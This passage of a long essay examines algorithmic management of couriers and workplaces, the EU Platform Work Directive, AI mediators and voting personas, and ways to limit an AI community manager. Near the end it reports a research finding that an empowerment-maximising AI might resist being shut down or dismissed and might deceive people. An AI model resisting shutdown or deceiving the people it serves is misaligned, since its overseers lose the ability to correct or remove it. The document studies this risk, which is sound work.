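Such strikes are surprising because couriers work alone, under constant monitoring, and often compete for the same orders. In *Riders on the Storm*, Tassinari and Maccarrone (2020) compared couriers in Britain and Italy to find out how solidarity developed despite these conditions. They use solidarity to mean that workers feel responsible for one another because they recognise shared interests, and are prepared to act on that responsibility.

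Several conditions helped couriers organise. Couriers waiting for orders gathered in the same squares and outside the same restaurants, and messaging groups kept them in touch afterwards. A pay cut that reached everyone at once gave them a common grievance. Experienced activists, mainly from small new unions in Britain and self-organised groups in Italy, supported them, while the large established unions were mostly uninvolved in the first years. *Labour Activism and Social Movement Unionism in the Gig Economy* (Chesta, Zamponi and Caciagli, 2019) documents self-organised couriers' collectives in Milan, Turin, Bologna and Florence.

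A company could get rid of a self-employed organiser by giving her no more work, without formally dismissing her. Turnover also made organising difficult. Plough's *Building Solidarity in Europe's Gig Economy* (2025) reports that most couriers stay in the job for months rather than years. Someone who expects to leave by spring has little reason to risk her income for a pay rise next summer. A group also has to keep replacing the people who know how to run it.

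Tassinari and Maccarrone particularly emphasise what couriers themselves did to overcome these constraints. The waiting places still matter, because they were a by-product of how the companies dispatched orders. An algorithmic manager could remove these meeting places, without any rule against organising, by telling couriers to spread out between deliveries. It might do so only because spreading out shortened delivery times.

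Software can discourage strikes even when it isn't designed to. Deliveroo in Italy let couriers with better attendance records choose their shifts first, and missing a booked shift lowered a courier's record. Simet and Bacciarelli recount that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against this system because it didn't distinguish between reasons for absence, and so penalised couriers who missed shifts to strike.

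Couriers have had mixed results in turning protest into lasting rights. The Turin tribunal decided in April 2018 that Foodora's couriers were not employees, but Italy's highest court held in 2020 that employment protections applied to them. Jacobin's *We're Not Self-Employed, We're Workers* (2021) credits strikes with forcing major delivery companies in Italy to recognise couriers as employees. Just Eat agreed to employ its couriers in March 2021, but prosecutors in Milan had told the delivery companies a month earlier to regularise some 60,000 workers, so the strikes were not solely responsible.

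The UK Supreme Court ruled in November 2023 that Deliveroo's couriers had no right to compulsory collective bargaining, largely because they could send a substitute and decide for themselves whether to work, a freedom many of them valued.

### Algorithmic management in ordinary workplaces

Offices, shops and warehouses now use similar software. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. According to New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work*, 90 percent of American companies and 79 percent of European ones used such tools. The share in Japan was about 40 percent.

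The survey covered 15 uses, from drawing up work schedules to monitoring the tone of phone calls and punishing poor performance, so these figures do not mean that nine in ten American firms treat their staff as Uber treats drivers. A later summary, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, adds that only the United States made heavy use of tools that evaluate workers.

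The survey is more informative about managers' discretion than about workers'. Managers thought the tools often improved their decisions, but complained that accountability was unclear and that the tools' logic was hard to follow. Danaher's doubts about human reviewers therefore apply to managers too.

Workers may not know that software is involved in managing them. About 1,400 European workers completed a survey run by UNI Europa, a federation of service unions, with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* reports that one in three did not know whether such software was used. People who answer a union's survey may not be typical, and neither survey measured how many decisions workers no longer make for themselves. The evidence that the software is common is therefore much better than the evidence about how much discretion it removes.

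### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's answer for platform workers is the Platform Work Directive, or *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024). Where a company directs and controls the work, the law must presume that the worker is an employee, and the company has to prove otherwise. The main rules on algorithmic management are these:

| Article | What platforms must do | What this leaves with the platform |
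|---|---|---|
| 7 | Not use automated systems to process data on emotions or private conversations, collect data off duty, or predict who will exercise rights such as collective bargaining | Monitoring of the work itself |
| 9 | Disclose which decisions software takes or supports, and the main factors and their relative importance | The choice of those factors |
| 10 | Have a human being take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account | The choice of that human being |
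| 11 | Explain automated decisions, give written reasons for serious ones, and answer a request for review within two weeks | The first review of its own decision |
| 13 | Inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems | The final decision |
| 20 | Provide a private and secure way for workers to contact one another and their representatives, without monitoring it | Running the channel, if it uses the platform's own infrastructure |

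Article 10 rules out fully automatic dismissal. To keep human oversight from becoming a formality, it also requires that overseers have the training and authority to override the software, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. Article 11 would help someone whose account was closed by mistake, but two weeks is a long time for a courier to go without income.

Article 20 deals most directly with isolation. Couriers would no longer have to rely on chance meetings outside restaurants, and the company could not read their messages or hide a call for a meeting, as the settlement's manager could. Article 9 also lets workers take their ratings and reviews to another platform, which makes it easier to leave.

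Most of the Directive's rules on algorithmic management also protect self-employed people, but consultation under Article 13 is only for representatives of workers with an employment relationship. These representatives have a right to be heard, with help from an expert of their choice, but no veto. The Directive gives workers information, reasons and a way to find one another, but they still have to bargain or strike to change the price of a delivery.

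The Directive does not bind platforms until a country writes it into national law. Of the 27 member states, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to an EUobserver count reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. As of late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch.

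Some workers already had part of this protection, since Spain introduced a presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium in 2023 (Littler, *EU Platform Work Directive*). Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026) reports that unions elsewhere warn of government plans to weaken existing labour law. The European Commission can take countries that missed the deadline to court, where they risk fines. Even after a country passes its law, enforcement is likely to be difficult because labour inspectorates, courts and data protection authorities may all be responsible, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing Article 20 of the EU Platform Work Directive*.

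## When AI agents take part in a community's decisions for its members

Couriers need time to organise, and the settlement's residents would too if the trust gave them a vote on the common fund. Ruth has a job and two children, so she would probably miss many of the meetings. An AI system could do part of the work in one of three roles.

| Role | What the AI does | What the member still does |
|---|---|---|
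| Mediator | Summarises what members think, or drafts a position they might share | Forms a view, criticises the draft and votes |
| Forecaster | Predicts how each member would vote, for example to draw up a shortlist | Votes, and may prove the forecast wrong |
| Delegate | Casts a vote that counts | Instructs the delegate beforehand and corrects it afterwards, if the rules let her |

### Drafting a statement for the group

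The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built on language models that are now several generations old. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and spent about 15 minutes on each:

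1. Every participant privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible statements for the group. A second predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system counted these rankings as votes to choose which drafts to show.
3. Participants ranked the drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system wrote new drafts that took account of the criticisms, and participants ranked those too.
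5. Participants chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The machine therefore mediates and forecasts, but people cast the votes.

In each of 75 groups of six, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator and wrote statements to compete with the machine's. These mediators had some training and were offered a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Its statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

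The criticisms improved the statements, and participants preferred the revised version to the first 64 to 68 percent of the time. When the researchers hid the criticisms from the machine, people ranked its new drafts lower, so they were not simply rewarding their own effort. Group members' views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The same team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the British population, which had 200 members according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

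In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the machine's success to the simulated election in the second step. They add that its first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but that the revised drafts gave minorities somewhat more weight. A designer could change this balance by changing how the system counts the predicted votes. Participants can reject any draft they see, but they can't vote for one that the simulated election has already eliminated.

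Critics have objected to the aim as well as the method, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their objections. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise already favours one idea of what deliberation is for. In a joint article, Oleart and Palomo Hernández claim that such technical fixes take the politics out of public questions. Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* likewise denies that democracy is "an optimization problem" and defends the friction of debate.

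These objections are strongest where members have to live with one another afterwards. Participants wrote to the machine in private and never had to face anyone they disagreed with. If the settlement resolved a noise dispute this way, it might get a good rule, but the neighbours would get no practice in hearing one another out. For a question that would otherwise go to an online poll, though, the machine adds reasons and a chance to object.

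### Personas that vote

The Californian village went further and let AI personas decide how to spend money. Residents used a system called Simocracy to create 82 personas, known as Sims, each with a "constitution" setting out its owner's values and priorities. *Bhutan AI Residency* (2026), a set of slides by Simocracy's makers, says a constitution takes five minutes to write. The Sims judged 35 proposals over ten rounds, with $1,000 to give away in each. The funded projects included a sauna, a study of trauma imaging and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets, according to Cosmos Institute.

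In every round, each participating Sim wrote down its reasons and marginal-value curves for the proposals. A marginal-value curve shows how much good the next dollar would do, given how much money a proposal already has. It normally slopes down because the first few hundred dollars buy what a project needs most. An optimiser called the S-Process then combined the curves and handed out the money in small amounts, giving each amount to the proposal where it appeared to do the most good.

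Suppose personas of Nora, Omar and Ruth have $600 to divide between a kiln and a playroom, in steps of $100. The table shows how much each persona values the next $100.

| Persona and proposal | Proposal has $0 | Has $100 | Has $200 | Has $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's: kiln | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Nora's: playroom | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar's: kiln | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Omar's: playroom | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
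| Ruth's: kiln | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruth's: playroom | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| **Total: kiln** | **13** | **10** | **7** | **4** |
| **Total: playroom** | **14** | **11** | **8** | **6** |

One way to combine the curves is to add them up. The playroom gets the first $100, because 14 is more than 13. The next $100 goes to the kiln, because 13 is more than 11, the value of a second $100 for the playroom. The two alternate until each has $300.

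The personas could instead take turns giving $100 to whichever proposal they value more at that point. Nora's persona chooses the kiln both times, while Omar's and Ruth's choose the playroom. The kiln gets $200 and the playroom gets $400.

The two methods also respond differently to exaggeration. If Nora's persona tripled all its figures, adding them up would give the kiln $400, but taking turns would still give it $200. To judge whether the result was fair, a resident would therefore need to know which method the optimiser used as well as what her persona had written.

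The S-Process comes from a charitable fund whose human recommenders read applications and discuss them over several meetings. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, the "S" stands for simulation, and the funders always have the final say. The village kept the optimiser but left out this final step, so the ledger recorded the result without anyone asking the Sims' owners for their explicit approval. Simocracy's slides describe a different procedure, in which the Sim does the reading and reports back to its owner, who confirms the decision.

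One owner told the organisers that a Sim had voted "pretty much how I would have". Another was fond of hers but corrected one of its votes. These two remarks are too few to show how accurately 82 Sims represented their owners. Even an accurate Sim would still have voted without its owner's approval.

### Whose opinion an agent gives

Better evidence on accuracy comes from Habermolt, a public website where agents deliberate for absent people. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It joins discussions at intervals she has chosen, if it judges that it has enough information to speak for her. It writes an opinion in her name, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks everyone's proposals. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, analysed 140 deliberations involving 159 agents.

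Agents working from their notes gave more similar opinions than agents that had just interviewed their users about the topic. Pairs of opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.745 without a fresh interview and 0.649 with one, on a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and neither did letting people bring agents from outside the website, though these presumably ran on a wider range of models.

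Only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, and people who sit through an interview may hold more unusual views. Similar opinions can also be accurate. Still, Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were partly expressing what language models tend to write about a topic, and the repeated opening words are hard to explain otherwise. The nearly unanimous Claude agents in Emergence AI's simulated town may have done the same.

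Habermolt's users could have corrected such errors by editing anything an agent had written for them, but only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suggest in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people do not check on an agent when nothing depends on the outcome. Ruth might give more attention to a fund that pays for her playroom than to a debate on a website.

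Agents that seek agreement also tend to produce vague statements. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of reaching a common statement and had two AI judges score the results. Habermolt's own method did best at producing statements the agents would recognise as theirs, but the judges gave those statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Asking one model to write something specific raised these scores to 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about how well that version represented the agents, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain. The results still lend some support to the complaint about consensus, because a group can agree on a principle without knowing what to do about it.

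### The case for sending an agent

Better interviews and structured notes might make agents more accurate. The argument for using them does not need perfect accuracy anyway:

1. Communities make many decisions without the members who have no time to take part.
2. An agent can bring an absent member's views into a decision at little cost to her.
3. Decisions that take account of more members' views are, other things equal, more democratic.
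4. Therefore communities should let members send agents.

The first premise is hard to deny. Low and Duys give the example of a tenants' committee that votes on a rent increase while most of the tenants are elsewhere. Tessler and colleagues describe a public consultation on how to allocate kidneys for transplant in the United States, which patients and doctors praised but which took 20 years. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* attributes such difficulties to a physical limit on how fast people take in language, about forty bits per second.

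The people who attend meetings are also an unrepresentative sample of the community. If the settlement discussed its fund on Tuesday evenings, Omar could attend more easily than Ruth, and the settlement would probably buy fewer playrooms. An agent with a rough idea of what Ruth wants might be better for her than having no one there to represent her.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because bringing someone's views into a decision can mean either informing the people who decide or voting on that person's behalf. If an agent tells the Tuesday meeting that Ruth needs childcare, and why, the other members can ask questions and allow for the possibility that it has misunderstood her. They can't do this if the agent just casts her vote. Low and Duys accept that predicting someone's preferences falls far short of having a mandate to act for them.

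### An agent that always votes as she would have

The usual reply to this argument is that taking part in decisions changes the people who do it. John Stuart Mill argued this in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He valued jury service and parish offices partly because they require people to weigh interests other than their own. Cosmos Institute worries about the loss of debate, and also that members with agents may accept less responsibility for results.

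To test whether this complaint is only about bad software, suppose that for five years Ruth's agent casts every vote exactly as she would have. By one standard, she has lost nothing. Low and colleagues cite work by Jarrett and others in which an agent is a faithful representative if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person herself.

The phrase "as she would have" could mean two things. It could mean how Ruth would vote on the views she holds now, before hearing anyone else. The agent would then preserve opinions that an evening's discussion might have changed, so its accuracy is a defect whenever she is wrong. Or it could mean how she would vote after hearing the arguments. The agent then has to predict how they would change her mind, and the fund benefits from better judgment that Ruth herself hasn't developed.

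This second kind of agent is a real achievement, and anyone who cares only about where the money goes should be content with it. But if the playroom turns out to be damp and the parents want to know why the community chose that building, Ruth cannot explain the choice or say what she would do differently, even though her vote helped to make it. Her neighbours have also lost something, because they never heard her objections in a form they could answer.

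The agent's accuracy also becomes harder to check. In the first year, Ruth can look at a vote and recognise it as the one she would have cast. By the fifth, she has no views on most of what the community does, and there may be no fact about how she would have voted apart from the agent's prediction. She could work out how she would vote by studying the question and talking to people, but then she would be doing the agent's work herself.

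Letting people choose their own rules can have a practical benefit. In Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman's game, people who wanted a fine cooperated more when their group had voted for it than when a computer imposed it. We don't know whether this benefit would survive if agents cast the votes. A rule that Ruth's agent approved while she slept may feel to her much like one set by the trust.

The reply has limits too. Voting on village purchases such as 3D printer filament improves few people's judgment. And if Ruth would otherwise have been at home putting her children to bed, the agent has not deprived her of any experience of self-government. Mill's argument supports giving her childcare on Tuesdays, but not leaving her unrepresented until she has it.

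The loss is greater for people who would otherwise have attended meetings. If 40 residents attend and 30 of them start sending agents, the other ten have few people left to argue with and may stop coming too, even though each of the 30 made a sensible choice about how to spend an evening. Edge Esmeralda predicted before the village opened that agents would broaden participation more than they deepened it, and planned to measure whether they led to better decisions or just more of them. Counting the members who had a vote cast for them would not answer this, because that number would rise even as attendance fell.

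### Six conditions, and 300 decisions a week

Cosmos Institute names several conditions that personas would have to meet before they could legitimately represent anyone, and the table lists six of them. The last column describes what would happen if the settlement's agents made 300 decisions a week, which software could easily do.

| Condition | What it requires | At 300 decisions a week |
|---|---|---|
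| Standing | Rules on who may have a persona and how much its vote counts | Survives, because software can apply rules that members set once |
| Correction | A way to fix mistakes made in a member's name | Survives for future votes, but past ones are hard to repair |
| Withdrawal | A way to stop the persona acting | Survives, if the member can then vote herself |
| Recusal | The persona sits out decisions in which its owner has a stake | Survives only for interests that somebody has declared |
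| Appeal | Someone who can hear a complaint and reverse a decision | Survives if appeals are rare and the money is not yet spent |
| Ratification | The member's explicit approval before a decision takes effect | Fails for single decisions |

If Ruth spent two minutes ratifying each decision, she would need ten hours a week, twice as long as her chores take. She would soon approve everything without reading it. Treating silence as approval would save her that time, but Habermolt's users were silent about nearly everything, and nobody can tell from their silence whether they agreed.

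Checking a sample of votes takes less effort but misses many mistakes. Suppose Ruth's agent misrepresents her in 5 percent of its votes, or 15 a week. If she checks ten votes chosen at random, she has only about a 40 percent chance of seeing any of the mistakes. Habermolt tries to improve the odds by emailing users each week about the action that another AI model rates as most likely to have misrepresented them. But that model compares the action with the agent's notes, so it is unlikely to catch an error in the notes themselves.

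Such errors also spread. When a Habermolt user corrects her agent's notes, the change affects later opinions, but earlier opinions based on the same mistake remain unless she finds and edits each one. Low and colleagues point out that this burden grows with the agent's activity. The problem would be worse in a community fund, because correcting an opinion does not recover money already spent on a sauna.

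Recusal also requires human attention. GainForest, which supports Simocracy, hosts a proposal for $1,000 to pay for the event that would introduce Simocracy to the village. The proposal does not name the fund it was meant for. If the Sims had considered it, a fair procedure would have had to settle whether the developers' own Sims could vote. Software can enforce an exclusion once someone has declared an interest, but residents are more likely than software to know who is a friend of the developers.

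Standing and withdrawal work best with large numbers, but they protect members least from day to day. A rule of one persona per person stops Omar from sending five agents to vote for his bicycle shed, but it doesn't help Ruth if her single agent has misunderstood her. Withdrawal would help her only if the community still held meetings she could attend instead.

Ratification can still work if members vote on fewer, larger decisions. Ruth could read and vote on a monthly budget for repairs, meals and projects, and let agents settle individual purchases within it. She would have one decision to consider instead of about 1,300, and her neighbours would have the same one, so they could discuss it over supper. But many small purchases can add up to a change nobody approved, such as a workshop slowly becoming a storeroom.

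Cosmos Institute wants its next experiment to compare activities led by people, activities led by agents with human ratification, and a mixture of the two. To tell whether ratification is a real check on the agents, the researchers would need to record how often people refuse. If an owner consents to the test beforehand, they could also insert a few decisions that contradict what she has written and see whether she notices.

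## Where the line between optimisation and self-determination is drawn

Ratification lets members check what the manager does on their behalf, but someone must first determine which decisions the manager may make. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed at least five ways to draw this line, and the invented settlement fares poorly under most of them.

### General rules that people can plan around

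In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that the rule of law requires a government to bind itself to general rules announced in advance, so that people can foresee how it will use its power and plan their lives accordingly. He contrasted setting rules for driving, as in the highway code, with ordering people where to go. A manager that followed this proposal would set general rules for the settlement in advance and let residents choose their own goals.

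Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took a similar position in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He had wondered why courts follow precedent, since later judges ought to know more than earlier ones. He came to accept the explanation that precedent makes courts predictable, so people can sign contracts and choose how to act knowing the legal consequences.

He then asks how a far more intelligent agent could help people without taking over their lives. Suppose an AI ensures that a woman will have at least $1 million. It forecasts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. Her work made no difference to the total, though she seems to have earned almost all of it, because the AI would have made up any shortfall. A second AI gives her $1 million at the start and then leaves her alone.

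| What she earns herself | Total with the first AI | Total with the second AI |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI gives her far more money, yet her own efforts matter more under it. Yudkowsky also worries that people who believe a helper will step in may stop trying, as some children of rich parents do.

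He suggests that a powerful AI could improve the rules of the world and otherwise not intervene. The rules would have to be stable and simple enough for people to use as engineers use gravity, knowing that there are no exceptions to ask for. The experiments with AI planners give this idea some practical support, since short rules that players could read did nearly as well as the neural networks they imitated.

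A predictable rule can still be terrible. Joseph Raz pointed out in 1977 that a legal system could deny people's human rights and conform to the rule of law better than many democracies do. Hayek hoped that general rules would restrain the people who make them, because those people would have to live under the rules too. This offers little protection in the settlement, because the trust's directors can live somewhere else.

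General rules also work badly in unusual cases, as the common-pool formula did when it took no account of whether a player was ill. Adding exceptions makes a rule fairer but harder to follow. One reader of *Free to Optimize* objected that good enough rules might be so complicated that applying them would itself require a mind. Someone replied that people can predict judges, whose reasoning is also complicated, because they reason in similar ways themselves. That reply works for human judges, but less well for a manager much cleverer than the residents.

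Under this proposal, the manager may keep the $20 charge for a missed shift, which residents can plan around. It may not use its forecasts to divide the fund or reassign homes case by case. After three refusals, Nora still had no way to know how to get a kiln. If the fund instead matched whatever residents raised for a project, up to $500, she would know what to do next. Matching would favour projects with well-off supporters, but residents could see the bias and argue about it.

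### Many communities and a way out

The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that any one community could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. His utopia, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a framework in which people can start, join and leave communities. A community may be as strict as its members like, but nobody may force others into it. An AI manager that followed this proposal would maintain the framework and leave each community's way of life alone.

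In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives the keeper of the framework more duties. He imagines a wizard who offers a ship and a map of uninhabited islands to any group large enough to start a colony. A central government stops the colonies from attacking or polluting one another and from broadcasting to colonies that don't want to listen. Alexander argues that disputes about whether somebody's way of life harms the social fabric never end, so it is better to let people live apart. Residents who think average satisfaction is a shallow aim could found a settlement that did not measure it.

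Children complicate this because they never chose their community. Alexander's government restricts how parents may raise them, sends a teacher to tell every child about the other islands, and gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket. Nozick also thought that children would have to learn what alternatives exist. Some communities would find such lessons intolerable. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, partly because further schooling threatened the Amish way of life. A framework that requires children to learn about other communities takes sides against such parents. It probably should, because the right to leave is of little use to teenagers who don't know where else they could live.

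The cost of leaving is a more serious problem for adults. Leaving would cost Ruth $12,600, and a free ticket would save her at most the $3,000 for removal and lost pay. Alexander's government also charges extra tax to people who use a community's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper, which could raise her costs. If her neighbours left with her, they could keep looking after her children and save her the $7,200 for childcare. The right to found a new community with others may therefore be more useful to Ruth than the right to leave alone. But a group would also need land, and the settlement's residents would have to find one another through the manager's notice feed.

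The central government also has to resolve conflicts. Suppose the settlement draws so much water from a river that farmers downstream lose their crops. The government must decide how much water is too much, and communities disagree about harm just as individuals do. The endless argument that Alexander wanted to avoid therefore starts again within the central government, which is the only body with an army. He could answer that it has far fewer questions to decide than a government that supervises private life. That is an improvement, but people in every community would still need some control over the central government.

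Nozick would probably allow the settlement as it is, because its residents joined as adults and can leave on two months' notice, and he accepts that communities may be paternalistic. Alexander would add that Ruth's children must hear about other places. Neither would give Nora any say over the fund. If the same manager ran every community within reach, moving would change very little for her.

### Decisions kept for people

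Under a third proposal, members make certain decisions themselves, even where the manager would make them better. Democracies already do something like this. A citizen may not sell her vote, although a buyer might value it more than she does, and a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty even if a statistical model has a better record. In a managed community, members might keep the power to choose the manager's objective, expel a neighbour and hear disputes.

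*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) considers the objection that human involvement slows progress. It argues in response that people whom a system no longer needs lose both their autonomy and any meaningful way to contribute. This argument supports keeping people involved somewhere, but it doesn't establish which decisions a community should keep.

Cosmos Institute argues that making political decisions shapes the people who make them, which suggests one criterion for which decisions to leave to residents. By that criterion, residents should settle a dispute about noise themselves, but the AI can handle an order for roof tiles. Residents should also choose the AI's objective, for a different reason, because whoever chooses it also influences every later decision.

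If residents judge each decision only by who would decide better, they will often choose the manager, and may end up handing over every decision without ever having chosen to hand over all of them. Fixing the list in advance can help prevent this.

However, particular people can be harmed when residents make a worse decision than the manager would have. If residents keep control of the housing list, favour their friends, and leave a child with asthma in a damp house that the manager would have avoided, it is hard to tell the child's parents that self-government matters regardless of the harm. A defender can reply that the manager could still warn the residents' meeting about the damp and leave the decision to the residents, who would then have to answer to the parents. This reply is weak where a mistake could kill somebody before anyone can correct it, and such decisions are poor ones to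 reserve for residents.

An AI manager may influence residents' decisions even when it only advises them. If it writes the summary of every dispute, residents may cast all the votes but still rely on its account of each neighbour. To avoid this, they would need to hear some of the witnesses themselves.

At present the settlement reserves no community-wide decisions for residents. Under this proposal, the manager would still schedule repairs, but residents would set the objective, settle disputes and probably control the housing list. The manager would give them its warnings about these decisions.

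### Permission that members can withdraw

A fourth proposal lets the manager optimise anything that the members have authorised, provided that they can withdraw their permission. This allows for different tastes, since some communities would rather not hold meetings about noise. It resembles Pettit's example of the drinker who gives a friend the key to his cupboard. The power to withdraw is essential because without it members could sign away their freedom. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery should not be enforced, because freedom cannot include the freedom to give it up.

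*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public should set the objectives, constraints and acceptable risks of AI systems that affect them. It adapts Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969), which separates real power from consultation that only looks like it. On the lowest of the paper's four tiers, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. Companies lead on the second tier and governments on the third. On the highest, citizens control the systems through bodies such as assemblies and local data trusts. The settlement's monthly ratings are a survey, so they belong on the lowest tier no matter how carefully the manager reads them.

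It can be unclear what members of a community have authorised an AI manager to do. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. A helper could tell him where the diamond is, open both boxes, hand him box B, burn box A, or secretly move the diamond into box A. Only the first two leave the decision with Fred. A vote to "raise satisfaction" does not specify which of these kinds of method the manager may use, so members would have to authorise its methods as well as its aims.

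A more serious problem is that the manager may influence the vote on its own future. Most of the persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured wore off, but a manager that spoke to everyone on the evening before a close vote could sway the result even if the effect were brief. The settlement could forbid it to campaign and remove its control of the notice feed for a month.

Residents could also make the AI manager's permission expire unless they vote to renew it. Suppose 70 of the community's 160 adults vote, 50 of them against the manager. It would stay if removing it required 81 votes, but lose its permission if renewal required 81. The renewal rule stops not voting from counting as consent, but low turnout might end a popular service, so a sensible version would allow a second ballot.

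The settlement fails this test because residents agreed to the manager only once, on joining, and can withdraw that agreement only by leaving. The trust could easily fix this by holding a binding vote every year. This would require no change to the software and would give the manager more of the authority that Lazar requires. But Nora might still lose every vote, so to protect her, the vote would have to come with some rights that no majority could remove.

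### Making people's power the objective

The remaining proposal changes what the manager pursues. Instead of satisfaction, it would try to increase the residents' own power. The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv gave this idea a mathematical form in 2005. They defined a person's empowerment as the maximum information that her actions can carry about later states of the world:

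empowerment = the maximum of [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)].

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what she did. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions.

Suppose Nora can spend Tuesday evening at the pottery wheel, at choir, in the kitchen or at home.

| What the manager does with her choice | *H*(*S*) | *H*(*S* given *A*) | Empowerment (bits) |
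|---|---|---|---|
| Carries it out | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Carries it out half the time, and otherwise picks one of the four at random | 2 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| Changes it to the kitchen every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a resident can reliably choose between four outcomes, her empowerment is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one of four. If the manager corrects every choice to the same outcome, her actions have no effect on the outcome and her empowerment is 0, even if she enjoys cooking. If the manager follows her choice half the time, she keeps less than a quarter of her empowerment.

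Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure power by the goals a person could achieve. For each possible goal, they take the probability *p* that she would achieve it if she tried, and calculate

power = log₂(the sum of *p*² over all goals).

Four goals that she is certain to achieve still give 2 bits, but four that she has only an even chance of achieving give 0, because squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals she can reliably achieve. The manager needs to model how people behave when they have a given goal, but it does not have to guess which goals they have.

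This would help Nora more than any measure of satisfaction. The settlement's present manager gains when she gives up pottery and rates her life a 9. A manager that followed Heitzig and Potham would count losing the pottery wheel as a loss even after she stopped wanting it.

The researchers tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. A test with one simulated person and one door provides little evidence about how this would work in a village, and the researchers call for tests with real people.

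Some likely side effects are less welcome. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) analyses simple models in which the robot offers people a manageable number of options and asks them to confirm commands they might have given by mistake. The robot will usually let people pause it but not destroy it, because destroying it would permanently remove the power they gain from its help. An AI manager of this kind might therefore block the dismissal that the fourth proposal depends on. It might also deceive people about one another if false beliefs helped them achieve more of their goals.

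Counting goals also ignores what they are worth. In 1979 the philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar complaint about counting restrictions. Communist Albania had abolished religion, but it had few traffic lights, so by a simple count its people might have been freer than Londoners. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the manager learns which goals people hold and gives those more weight. But if it learns from current wishes, it will stop giving pottery extra weight when Nora loses interest, and the measure again won't reflect what has happened to her.

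Another difficulty is that giving one person more options can take power from someone else. If Omar gets a key to Ruth's house, he gains power and she loses some. The manager's total partly accounts for this, because it includes her loss as well as his gain, and Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. For people with *n* certain options each, their measure amounts to a penalty of 1/*n*ˣ per person, which the manager tries to keep low. They show that when *x* is 1, no gain by one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options.

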